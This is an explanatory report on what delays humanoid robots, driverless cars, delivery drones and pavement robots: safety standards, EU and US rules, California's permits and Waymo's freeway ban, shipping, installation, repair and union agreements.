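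The two votes take about half a year even if nobody objects, and the experts need time to answer comments, so publication before late 2027 looks unlikely. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027, while New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) estimates a wait of three to four years. Neither explains its estimate well, but the longer one is possible, because ISO members were already voting on a draft of the ISO 10218 revision in 2021 and the revision came out only in 2025. 2028 seems a reasonable guess for ISO 25785-1.

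The supplier Novanta, which takes part in the work, describes meetings where manufacturers and safety engineers spend several days debating the draft (Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*). This is slow, but the experts have to agree on questions that nobody had to answer for a fixed arm, such as what a robot should do when it can't stop without falling.

A robot used in a shop, hospital or home needs to meet a different standard. ISO 13482 has covered personal care robots since 2014, and its revision extends to service robots in commercial use. The revision was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for service robots*. The same humanoid could therefore need one assessment for a warehouse and another for a supermarket.

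Makers can avoid some of these problems by putting a humanoid's upper body on a wheeled base that stays upright without power. This robot still wouldn't have its own finished ISO standard, because the one for other industrial mobile robots is only a working draft, according to ISO. But its maker could use R15.08, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, and the robot would be much easier to make safe.

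Certifiers sometimes approve robots before the relevant standard is final. In February 2013 a Japanese certifier approved HAL, a wearable robot from Cyberdyne, under a draft of ISO 13482, a year before ISO published the standard. A humanoid maker could likewise seek certification under a draft of ISO 25785-1, but might have to repeat some of the work if the final version differs.

### European rules from January 2027

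The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to every machine that a company places on the market from that date, even if the design is old. The maker of an ordinary machine can assess it internally, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

The rules are stricter for a safety function that relies on machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess it. A humanoid clearly falls under this rule if it learns to recognise people during use and relies on recognising them to stop in time. A learned system that only decides which box to pick up next probably doesn't, because it performs no safety function.

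It is less clear whether the rule covers a person detector that the maker trains with machine learning and then freezes, because the detector doesn't change by itself and the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A cautious maker would ask a notified body before setting a sales date. Agility plans to expand in Europe in early 2027, just as the rules change.

A machine that follows a listed European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. DIN, the German standards body, records that work on a European version of ISO 25785-1 began in January 2026. Humanoid makers can sell in Europe before that version is finished and listed, but they have to demonstrate compliance by other means, which takes more work and makes the outcome harder to predict.

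Interempresas' *Almacenes automáticos y Reglamento (UE) 2023/1230*, an article on automated warehouses, separates responsibility for the whole system from responsibility for each machine. If robots, conveyors and lifts work as a single system, the integrator that combines them may have to assess the combination as a new machine, and a humanoid's own certificate would be only one part of that assessment.

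The EU's AI Act would have added another set of duties for high-risk AI in machines, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved machinery out of that part of the Act. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace safety. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*). The AI Act can still apply to a robot's other functions. A function that rates workers' performance, for example, could count as high-risk from December 2027.

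Ståhl and Romani, two European trade union officials, object to the interim arrangement. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to notice a worker and never brakes, leaving no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Makers can follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

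Most of those AI standards don't exist yet either. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). These delays were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, so missing standards can delay safety protections rather than the products they cover.

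### American law, customers and insurers

Industrial robots generally don't need government safety approval before they are sold in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. Its General Duty Clause requires them to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and other rules cover machine guards, electrical equipment and cutting the power during repairs. An employer can in theory use a humanoid that meets no robot standard, but would find it hard to defend that choice after an accident.

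According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, large customers such as Amazon and GXO also require robots at their fulfilment centres to pass an on-site audit by a nationally recognised testing laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA has approved for such work. The auditors check for mechanical hazards, electric shock risks and dangerous interactions with people.

Digit passed such an audit in November 2025. Agility was then able to extend Digit's work from tending sorting walls, where items for different orders go into separate compartments, to recycling empty totes. The result applies only to the audited site, and the approval came from the laboratory, not OSHA. The audit also didn't show that people could work beside Digit without a barrier, since every Digit in use at the time worked behind one.

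Insurers want a common standard too. "We need a way for insurers to understand the risk they are underwriting," Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told Stacker. Agility is building a certification scheme for them. Without one, an insurer may charge more for an unfamiliar robot or exclude it from a policy. A warehouse operator might then keep the robot behind a fence even where the law doesn't require it.

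### China and Japan

A draft guideline from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover terms, interfaces, testing, grades of ability, safety and ethics. Public comment on the draft closed on 23 September 2026. Common tests could save Chinese buyers time, but foreign certifiers may not accept the results.

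Japan's workplace rules generally require a fence or similar barrier around an industrial robot with a motor above 80 watts. In December 2013 the labour ministry clarified that an employer could omit the barrier if a risk assessment showed that workers were not in danger, or if the robot met the relevant ISO standards. Employers will find it hard to use the ISO option for a humanoid until ISO 25785-1 is ready, so they have to rely on their own risk assessments.

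### Software that changes after certification

Engineers can estimate how often a conventional safety circuit fails from the known failure rates of its switches, chips and wires. This method doesn't work for an AI model that detects people, because the model can mistake a crouching worker for a box even when the computer running it works perfectly.

To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a robot fails dangerously less than once per million hours, its maker would need about three million hours of operation without such a failure. Agility's robots had logged just over 65,000 hours by September 2026, about 2% of that, and they worked behind barriers. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would take a year and a half to reach three million hours. If the maker changed the model every month, the fleet would run each version for only about 167,000 hours.

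Even a very accurate person detector can fail often in a large fleet. Suppose each of 500 robots meets people 100 times a day, and the detector misses one person in 10,000. The fleet would miss five people a day. Most of those misses would probably do no harm, but the maker would need a second safeguard, such as a separate sensor or a low speed limit.

Makers usually keep AI out of the safety function. A simple, fixed controller limits the robot's speed and where it can move, and because this controller overrides the AI model, the maker can change the model freely. This works well for a robot arm, but a humanoid also needs its balance software to reach a safe position. If that software is learned, an update that improves walking could also change how the robot kneels in an emergency, and the maker would then have to repeat the stopping tests.

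Agility proposes that makers using AI in safety functions measure how well a model performs and what makes it fail, then keep monitoring it in use to catch new conditions and declining performance. The company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the subject. Its robot uses Nvidia's IGX Thor, a safety-rated computer, to run the software that detects people.

Nvidia runs an inspection laboratory that checks Digit's safety software and AI before an outside body makes the final decision on certification. According to Nvidia, the American accreditation body ANAB has confirmed that the laboratory is competent and impartial. But Nvidia also sells the computer that its laboratory helps to assess, so the final certifier's independence matters.

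European law requires a new assessment after an update only if the change is substantial, which roughly means that the original maker did not plan for it and that it creates a new danger or increases a risk enough to require new protection. A maker can therefore avoid some new assessments by describing its planned updates, and their limits, in the original one. From January 2027, machines must also identify the software they need to operate safely and record every intervention in it, according to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*. These records would help investigators work out which version was running when someone got hurt.

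### Does certification delay robots or prevent injuries?

Companies have sold humanoids to laboratories and for shows despite the lack of standards, but certification matters more to warehouse operators who want robots to work among their staff.

Ding and colleagues consider certification the main obstacle to that kind of work, and some commercial evidence supports their view. Agility's revenue was about $1.8 million in 2025, when all its robots needed barriers. It has about $300 million in multiyear orders, though I-Connect007 reports that the orders for Digit 5 are conditional. Customers seem to want a robot that works without a fence much more than one that needs it, but conditional orders can fall through, and Digit 5 also lifts heavier loads, which may explain some of the demand.

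Earlier Digit robots couldn't work among people because they lacked the ability to detect them reliably, which a finished standard would not have fixed. In March 2025 Agility planned to release Digit 5 by the end of the year, according to Contrary Research. The company unveiled it about nine months late, with full commercial availability targeted for early 2027 (OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*). These dates don't show whether engineering, certification or money caused the delay.

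The missing standard, ISO 25785-1, will start to delay deployment once Digit 5 or a rival can demonstrably work near people. If that happens in early 2027 and the standard appears in 2028, cautious customers may wait a year or more, while others may accept an assessment based on existing standards. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months, before the standards are ready.

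A strong argument for early certification is that industrial robots have killed people. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) traces modern safety rules to an accident at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979, when a parts-retrieval robot struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker who had gone into the storage area to fetch parts.

Deaths have been rare. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Most involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance, when workers have to go inside the fence. These figures don't show how often humanoids will hurt people, but they suggest that the risk is greatest when no fence separates workers from the robot. Humanoids that operate without fences would expose many more workers to that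 risk.

An early accident could also turn customers and governments against all humanoids, including the safer ones. Damion Shelton, another of Agility's founders, told the US Senate that safety often lags behind technical ability and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton (2026)). He wants companies to gain experience in controlled workplaces first.

Agility Robotics has a commercial interest in this approach. It is leading the development of the standard its rivals will have to meet, and it asks the government in *Safeguarding America’s Humanoid Future* to favour voluntary standards over prescriptive regulation. But whoever writes the rules, the fall that followed a lost connection is a good reason to test these robots behind a fence first.

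For closed workplaces, waiting a year for a sound standard seems reasonable, since fenced robots can keep working in the meantime. Homes will take much longer, because they have children, pets and clutter, and no safety manager to check the site before the robot starts work. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI, told Koetsier that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in building systems that learn from every failure. Hurst thinks household humanoids are more than ten years away.

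## Getting a permit to operate in streets and airspace

A robot normally needs an operating permit to use public streets or airspace, but not to work in a private warehouse. A warehouse manager can train the staff and keep visitors out, but nobody can train or exclude all the cyclists, children and fire crews on a city street. Traffic law is also written for a human driver who holds a licence, follows a police officer's hand signals and pays fines, so lawmakers have to decide who takes on those duties when there is no driver.

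In the United States, three levels of government share the authority, and the split depends on the machine.

| Machine | National role | State role | City role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls | Decides who may drive on its roads and often who may carry paying passengers | Usually limited to parking, kerbs and emergencies |
| Delivery drone | Controls flights and certifies operators | Little say over flights | Decides where a company can build a launch site |
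| Pavement robot | Almost none | May set weight and speed limits | May require permits, cap numbers or ban the robots |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve new car models before they go on sale. Makers declare that their cars meet the federal standards, and the agency can demand a recall later. So the permission a driverless-car company has to wait for comes mostly from the states.

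### California's permits

California splits responsibility for permitting self-driving cars between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on the state's roads, first in tests with a safety driver, then in tests without one, and finally in commercial use, which it calls deployment. A company with only a testing permit is limited in what it can earn from the public, according to the California DMV (2021). To carry paying passengers, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

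Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has been through every stage.

| Permission | Date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without a driver (DMV) | October 2018 | About six months after the state's rules first allowed it |
| Deployment (DMV) | September 2021 | Under nine months after Waymo applied |
| Paid rides with a safety driver (CPUC) | February 2022 | Five months after the DMV's permit |
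| Paid rides without a driver, San Francisco (CPUC) | August 2023 | Eight months after Waymo applied |
| Paid rides without a driver, Los Angeles (CPUC) | March 2024 | Six weeks after Waymo applied |

The 2018 permit was the state's first for cars without a human driver, and it covered 40 cars around Mountain View and some nearby towns, according to StateScoop. The longest wait at the CPUC came before the August 2023 vote. San Francisco officials opposed the permit because stalled driverless cars had got in the way of fire engines, and the commission postponed its vote twice, though the city could not veto the permit. Approval for Los Angeles took much less time, probably because the CPUC had already settled the main questions.

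Each permit also covers a defined area. The DMV greatly enlarged Waymo's area on 21 November 2025, but the company still needed the CPUC's approval before it could serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

In April 2026 the DMV approved new rules that extend the same three stages to heavy lorries. A maker must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Forty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in under two weeks, and a start-up with five cars would need 100 days. Preparing the safety evidence and waiting for the agencies to review it are likely to take longer than the driving.

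### How much of Waymo's time went on permits

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its prototypes. This was the company's first ride on public roads without a driver. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until nearly eight years later.

| Period | Progress | Length | What took the time |
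|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 to late 2017 | From one ride in Austin to driverless testing in Phoenix | 2 years | Engineering |
| Late 2017 to October 2020 | Driverless service opens to the public in Phoenix | 3 years | Engineering |
| October 2020 to November 2022 | CPUC allows free driverless rides for the public in San Francisco | 2 years | Engineering and permits |
| November 2022 to August 2023 | CPUC allows paid driverless rides in San Francisco | 9 months | Permits |
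| August 2023 to November 2025 | Public freeway rides begin | 27 months | Mostly engineering |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | Service reaches 15 metropolitan areas | 1 year | Expansion, local permits and two freeway pauses |

Waymo's record in Phoenix is the best evidence that engineering took most of the time. Arizona had no permit system like California's, but Waymo still needed about three years to go from driverless testing to a public service there. Similarly, California's 2018 testing permit already included highways with speed limits of 65 miles an hour, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), but Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, Fox News reports.

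The waits for permission add up to at most 28 of the 94 months between Mahan's ride and August 2023. They delayed Waymo by less than that, because it kept testing and improving its software during them. Paid driverless service reached San Francisco 34 months after Phoenix, but San Francisco's streets are harder to drive, which may explain part of the gap. The clearest delay is the eight months before the August 2023 vote, when Waymo could already carry the public without a driver but couldn't charge fares.

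Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). The next doubling took roughly a year and a half, to more than half a million rides a week in November 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

### How California took back permission for freeways

A company can lose a permit much faster than it gained it. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, received its deployment permit on the same day as Waymo, and both won CPUC approval in the same vote in August 2023. That October, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped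 driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

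Waymo restricted its freeway driving the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. For a driverless fleet, a recall can be just a software update. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the pause started. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described the return as still under way on 29 July.

The fix didn't last, and on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a separate incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

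On 11 November, six days after the Route 101 incident, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The order restricts both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so the company can't test a fix on those freeways without a driver. The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that its corrective action works, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

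Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere, although California's order applies only in California. Waymo had been using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, so customers in three other states also lost their freeway rides.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. Waymo had finished the software update for the intersection recall on 6 November. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and on 30 November the company still had no remedy for the freeway fault, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important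 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

If the second fix took as long as the first, Waymo's cars could return to freeways in late December, but the DMV may well want more evidence this time.

### What a delay costs in injuries

Keeping a safe driverless car off the road can cause injuries, because people drive those miles instead. Waymo found that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. At these rates, each million miles that its cars drive in place of people would avoid about 3.1 injury crashes.

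Waymo reported in an earlier safety update that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. If a regulator stopped the whole service for a month at that scale, there would be about 54 more injury crashes.

The cost of the eight-month wait for paid rides in San Francisco depends on how Waymo would have grown without it.

| If approval had come eight months earlier | Extra driverless miles | Injury crashes avoided |
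|---|---|---|
| Waymo would have doubled its service of May 2023 for those eight months | 3.5 million | 11 |
| All of Waymo's later growth would also have come eight months earlier | 139 million | 430 |

The first row assumes ten miles per ride. The second row is so much higher because, without the wait, Waymo would now have an extra eight months of driving at today's scale or above. The true figure is probably closer to the first row, since Waymo could keep improving its software, building its fleet and giving free rides while it waited.

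These estimates depend on a figure Waymo produced about itself, although its methods come from peer-reviewed papers and it publishes the data. Waymo raised the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the reduction would be smaller against careful taxi drivers. The estimates also assume that every Waymo mile replaces a mile in a human-driven car, but some passengers would have walked or taken a bus, and the cars drive some miles empty.

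Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles for anyone to estimate their death rate with much confidence. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three people would have died over that distance.

An independent study broadly supports the injury figure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute relied on Waymo for the mileage, because companies don't have to report it. Other driverless-car companies hadn't published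 theirs, so nobody could calculate their crash rates.

### Why regulators may still want to go slowly

An average crash rate is a poor guide to a danger that is rare but present in every car. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so many of them can make the same mistake at once, as the seven cars in the Bay Area did on a single day. None of the closed-lane incidents behind November's recall caused a collision or an injury, so they don't raise Waymo's crash rate, even though a car driving at speed among road workers could kill several people.

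Software fixes have also failed more than once. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, and that most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place. Waymo issued another recall in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

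The 82% figure can't be used to predict whether the freeway ban will prevent or cause injuries, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The ban still lets Waymo operate on city streets, where the evidence of a benefit is strong. Restricting the permit therefore looks like a better response than suspending it, as the DMV did with Cruise.

Under California's 2026 rules, local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to driverless cars, and the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars ignore the closure, according to Sierra Daily News.

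### Delivery drones

American drone companies spent years without a general rule for long flights. From 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a basic rule for small commercial drones that required the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight. This requirement makes most deliveries uneconomic. Companies that wanted to fly further had to ask for a waiver or exemption. Most delivery companies also needed an air carrier certificate, as a small airline does, and an environmental review of their planned service areas.

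Amazon announced its delivery drones in December 2013. It received an air carrier certificate in August 2020, made its first American customer deliveries in December 2022, and got permission to fly beyond the operator's sight without ground observers in May 2024. Amazon also redesigned its drone several times and some test aircraft crashed, so regulation doesn't account for all ten years.

Zipline, another American company, offers a better comparison because it used similar aircraft in two countries. It began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016. The FAA first allowed it to make commercial deliveries beyond the operator's sight without observers in September 2023, almost seven years later. Before that, Zipline had flown some medical supplies in North Carolina from 2020 under a special waiver. The United States has many more low-flying aircraft than Rwanda, so some extra caution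 was reasonable. But the drones could clearly do the job, and American rules were a major reason Zipline made so few deliveries in the United States.

Case-by-case approval becomes a bigger problem as a company expands. The FAA's target for deciding on ordinary waivers is 90 days. Suppose a company needs a separate approval for each of 20 towns and has the staff to pursue four at a time. Even if the FAA always met that target, the last approval would arrive after 15 months. Under a general rule, the company could qualify once and then open new sites as fast as it could build them.

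Writing a general rule has been slow too. An FAA advisory committee recommended one in March 2022, and the agency published its proposal, known as Part 108, in August 2025. Under the proposal, a company with up to 100 active delivery drones, each weighing no more than 110 pounds with its load, would need a permit rather than an airline-style certificate. The maker would declare that the drone meets accepted standards. A new foreign-made model would still have to satisfy the import rules for drones.

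### Delivery robots on pavements

Small wheeled robots that deliver meals and groceries are slower and lighter than cars, and some governments have readily allowed them. Virginia passed the first American state law for them in February 2017, and it took effect that July. Since April 2023, companies in Japan have been able to run slow delivery robots on pavements after notifying local authorities, without applying for a permit for each route.

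San Francisco's legislators, by contrast, voted in December 2017 to allow the robots only for testing, with a limit of three per company and nine in the whole city. The city issued its first permit 20 months later, in August 2019, to the delivery company Postmates. Under that limit, better robots would have made almost no difference to how many operated there. Toronto's council voted in December 2021 to ban the robots from pavements and cycle lanes, partly because they could obstruct people with disabilities.

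A humanoid that carries parcels from a van to a front door could need the same kind of permission. Legislators wrote the existing laws with small wheeled machines in mind, and the limits vary widely. Virginia's 2017 law covered robots weighing less than 50 pounds without their cargo, while Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed up to 550. The fourth version of Agility's Digit, at about 143 pounds, would have been too heavy for Virginia's law but not for Pennsylvania's. A company planning a national service would have to check each state's definition and then each city's rules, and might have to leave some cities out.

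## Shipping, installing and maintaining the machines

After a robot has all its approvals, shipping it usually takes weeks, and installing and testing it in the workplace takes months and sometimes years.

### Batteries and customs

A humanoid robot with a lithium-ion battery counts as dangerous goods for transport, because a damaged cell can start a fire that is hard to put out. The battery design has to pass United Nations tests that simulate low air pressure, vibration, impact and short circuits. The tests commonly take a month or two, but a maker only has to do them once per design.

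Air freight rules limit each package of equipment to 5 kilograms of lithium-ion batteries on a passenger aircraft and 35 kilograms on a cargo aircraft. A humanoid robot's battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours weighs roughly 10 to 25 kilograms, so the robot normally has to travel by cargo aircraft or ship. Airlines refuse damaged batteries altogether, which can slow the return of a broken robot.

Shipping by sea from China to the United States takes about a month door to door, and a customs inspection can add days or occasionally weeks. The podcast Robot Comparisons gives a lead time of six months or more for custom humanoid orders in Asia, but most of that is probably production time.

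Some American start-ups have looked for faster ways to get robots and parts. In April 2026 a San Francisco venture capitalist went to Shenzhen with a shopping list from friends at robotics companies, according to The Information. He arranged to ship complete humanoids home, but carried parts for motion control, power and signals in a suitcase. Bringing in parts this way is not smuggling if the traveller declares them and pays any duty.

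The United States ended its duty-free exemption for small parcels from China in May 2025, so even a cheap motor controller needs customs paperwork. That is a more likely cause of the trip than the FCC's restriction on foreign robots, which came three months after the trip and doesn't cover parts. The story suggests that normal delivery was slow enough to make carrying parts in a suitcase attractive, but it doesn't show how many days the start-ups were losing, or whether customs, carriers or suppliers caused the delay.

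Carrying parts in luggage can help with building a prototype but not with mass production. A leg joint from Unitree's H1 weighs about 1.9 kilograms, so a suitcase with a 23-kilogram limit holds at most twelve, fewer than half the joints in a typical humanoid.

### Preparing the site

Before the robots arrive, the integrator surveys the building for slopes, floor damage, weak Wi-Fi and places to put chargers. Power is easy to supply for a few robots but harder for a large fleet. If each robot drains a 3-kilowatt-hour battery in three hours, a hundred robots draw about 100 kilowatts on average, and more when many charge at once. If the building lacks that much spare capacity, getting new electrical equipment may take months.

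The robots also need instructions from the customer's software. At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Agility's humanoid robot Digit lifts totes from mobile robots onto conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that Agility's Arc software coordinates each handoff. According to The Robot Report, Arc also connects to the warehouse management system, which tracks stock and orders. Upgrading any of these systems can require testing the connections again.

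The site needs a risk assessment, and its staff have to learn how to pick up a dropped tote, restart a robot and cut its power before reaching into its work area.

### From trial to fleet

In the best-documented humanoid projects, the trial has taken much longer than the setup. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary tested the humanoid robot Digit for a year at its plant in Woodstock, Ontario, then signed a contract on 19 February 2026 to rent seven of the robots from April, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions. Nexithon Technologies cites press reports that three of the seven were being set up that month.

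GXO contracted for the humanoid robot Digit in June 2024 but did not announce an expansion until October 2026 (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). Work at the new sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee, will start in early 2027, about two and a half years after the contract.

Other kinds of robot can take as long. FedEx and the robotics company Dexterity spent several years developing and testing robots that load lorry trailers before they announced in July 2026 an expansion beyond the pilot site (Dexterity (2026)).

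None of these projects has yet produced a large humanoid fleet, but large fleets of wheeled robots already exist. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots carry shelves to workers. By the end of 2014 it had about 15,000 of these robots in ten warehouses. Amazon could lay out its buildings around the robots and repeat the same installation many times.

Amazon's work with humanoids has moved more slowly. It announced in 2023 that it would test Digit, but Nexithon Technologies lists no later deployment. Walmart's project with Bossa Nova Robotics more clearly stalled. Walmart began testing the company's shelf-scanning robots in about 50 shops in 2017, reached about 500 shops and planned to double that number. It ended the contract in November 2020 after finding that workers could get similar results. Because Walmart had already installed the robots in hundreds of shops, a weak return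 explains the failure better than difficulty deploying them does.

Installation work depends more on the number of sites than on the number of robots. Agility had nine committed customer sites in October 2026 and wants up to 25 by the end of 2027. If each new site occupies one team for five months, including a 90-day pilot, Agility would need about six teams working continuously to reach 25. GXO plans to use 1,000 Apollo robots. Putting ten in each of 100 buildings would require five times as many site surveys, software links and risk assessments as putting 50 in each of 20 buildings.

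### How much of the cost is installation?

For factory arms, the robot itself is roughly a third of the total cost, averaged worldwide. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) valued the robots sold in 2017 at $16.2 billion, and estimated that software, other equipment and engineering brought the total to about $48 billion. The integrator's labour is less than the remaining two-thirds, which also includes hardware such as grippers and fences.

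Rental contracts for humanoid robots don't separate the cost of the machine from the cost of installing and maintaining it. GXO rents its Digit robots from Agility, which manages them through its software (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More*). Agility's largest order is worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, or about $100,000 per robot per year. The company's example of $500,000 per robot over five years gives the same rate. At 4,000 working hours a year, that is $25 an hour.

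Without Chinese components, the parts for Tesla's Optimus would cost an estimated $131,000, which is only about a quarter of that $500,000. The rest has to cover assembly, installation, software, repairs, development and profit.

Experience can reduce these costs. The chief executive of Formic, an American company that installs robots for manufacturers, told the economist Susan Helper that it had cut the cost of deployment by about 60%, a claim she quoted to Congress (Helper (2026)). Most of the saving came from working at more than 100 sites, but part came from designing a cheaper robot, so the cost of integration may have fallen by less than 60%.

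### Insurance and repairs

A rental company usually insures the robot, while the employer's insurance covers injured staff. Premiums are unlikely to decide whether a project goes ahead. Insuring a $100,000 robot at 2% a year would add $2,000 to a yearly rent of $100,000. An insurer's refusal to cover the robots would be more serious, because the warehouse operator might have to keep them switched off until it found another insurer.

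Repairs could have a larger effect on how many robots are working. Suppose each of a humanoid's 28 joints runs for an average of 20,000 hours before it fails. The robot would then have a joint failure about every 714 hours, or every 65 days if it works 4,000 hours a year.

| Time to repair a joint | Share of time the robot is available | Robots needed to keep 100 available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day, with spares on site | 98% | 102 |
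| 2 weeks, with parts from abroad | 82% | 122 |

A warehouse with a stock of joints and a trained technician therefore needs far fewer spare robots. The failure rate here is invented, and real rates are hard to estimate because the machines are new. Digit's 65,000 operating hours equal only about 16 years of work by one robot.

Support also differs between makers. SVRC's *Humanoid Robot Supply Chain in 2026* says Unitree has repair partners in North America, Europe and Asia, and calls Unitree's repair service the strongest among humanoids that anyone can buy. SVRC leases robots, so it benefits from buyers' worries about repairs.

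### Agreements with workers

A union agreement can keep an employer from using a working machine for years. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. The contract they ratified in February 2025 bans fully automated equipment until September 2030. Ports can add partly automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing.

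Humanoids have already caused a similar dispute. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea said that none of the new robots could enter the company's plants without an agreement. Hyundai plans to first use the Atlas humanoid in 2028 at its factory in the American state of Georgia, where that union doesn't represent the workers. A union's objections may therefore affect where a company uses robots as well as when.

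In Germany, an employer with a works council, an elected body of employees, needs the council's agreement to introduce equipment that can monitor staff, which could include a humanoid with cameras. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This can add months, but Germany still has the third-highest density of factory robots in the world, so consultation doesn't rule out heavy use. Helper argues that involving workers in the design also improves the results, because they notice faults early and suggest better ways to use the machine.

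### Why small firms use fewer robots

Only 8.3% of American manufacturing firms use robots, according to *A Time to Act*, a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank that campaigns for more automation. Much of the work of planning an installation is the same for one robot as for ten. If that work costs $60,000, it adds $6,000 per robot for a firm installing ten, but $60,000 for a firm installing one.

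Helper describes three barriers small manufacturers face in adopting robots. They often lack engineers who can redesign a process around a robot, and one failed project could bankrupt them. They also struggle to find workers who can run and improve the new equipment. And they have trouble financing it, because loans of $1 million to $5 million are too small for large banks and too big for many community lenders. Some can't justify a loan because their customers won't promise enough orders.

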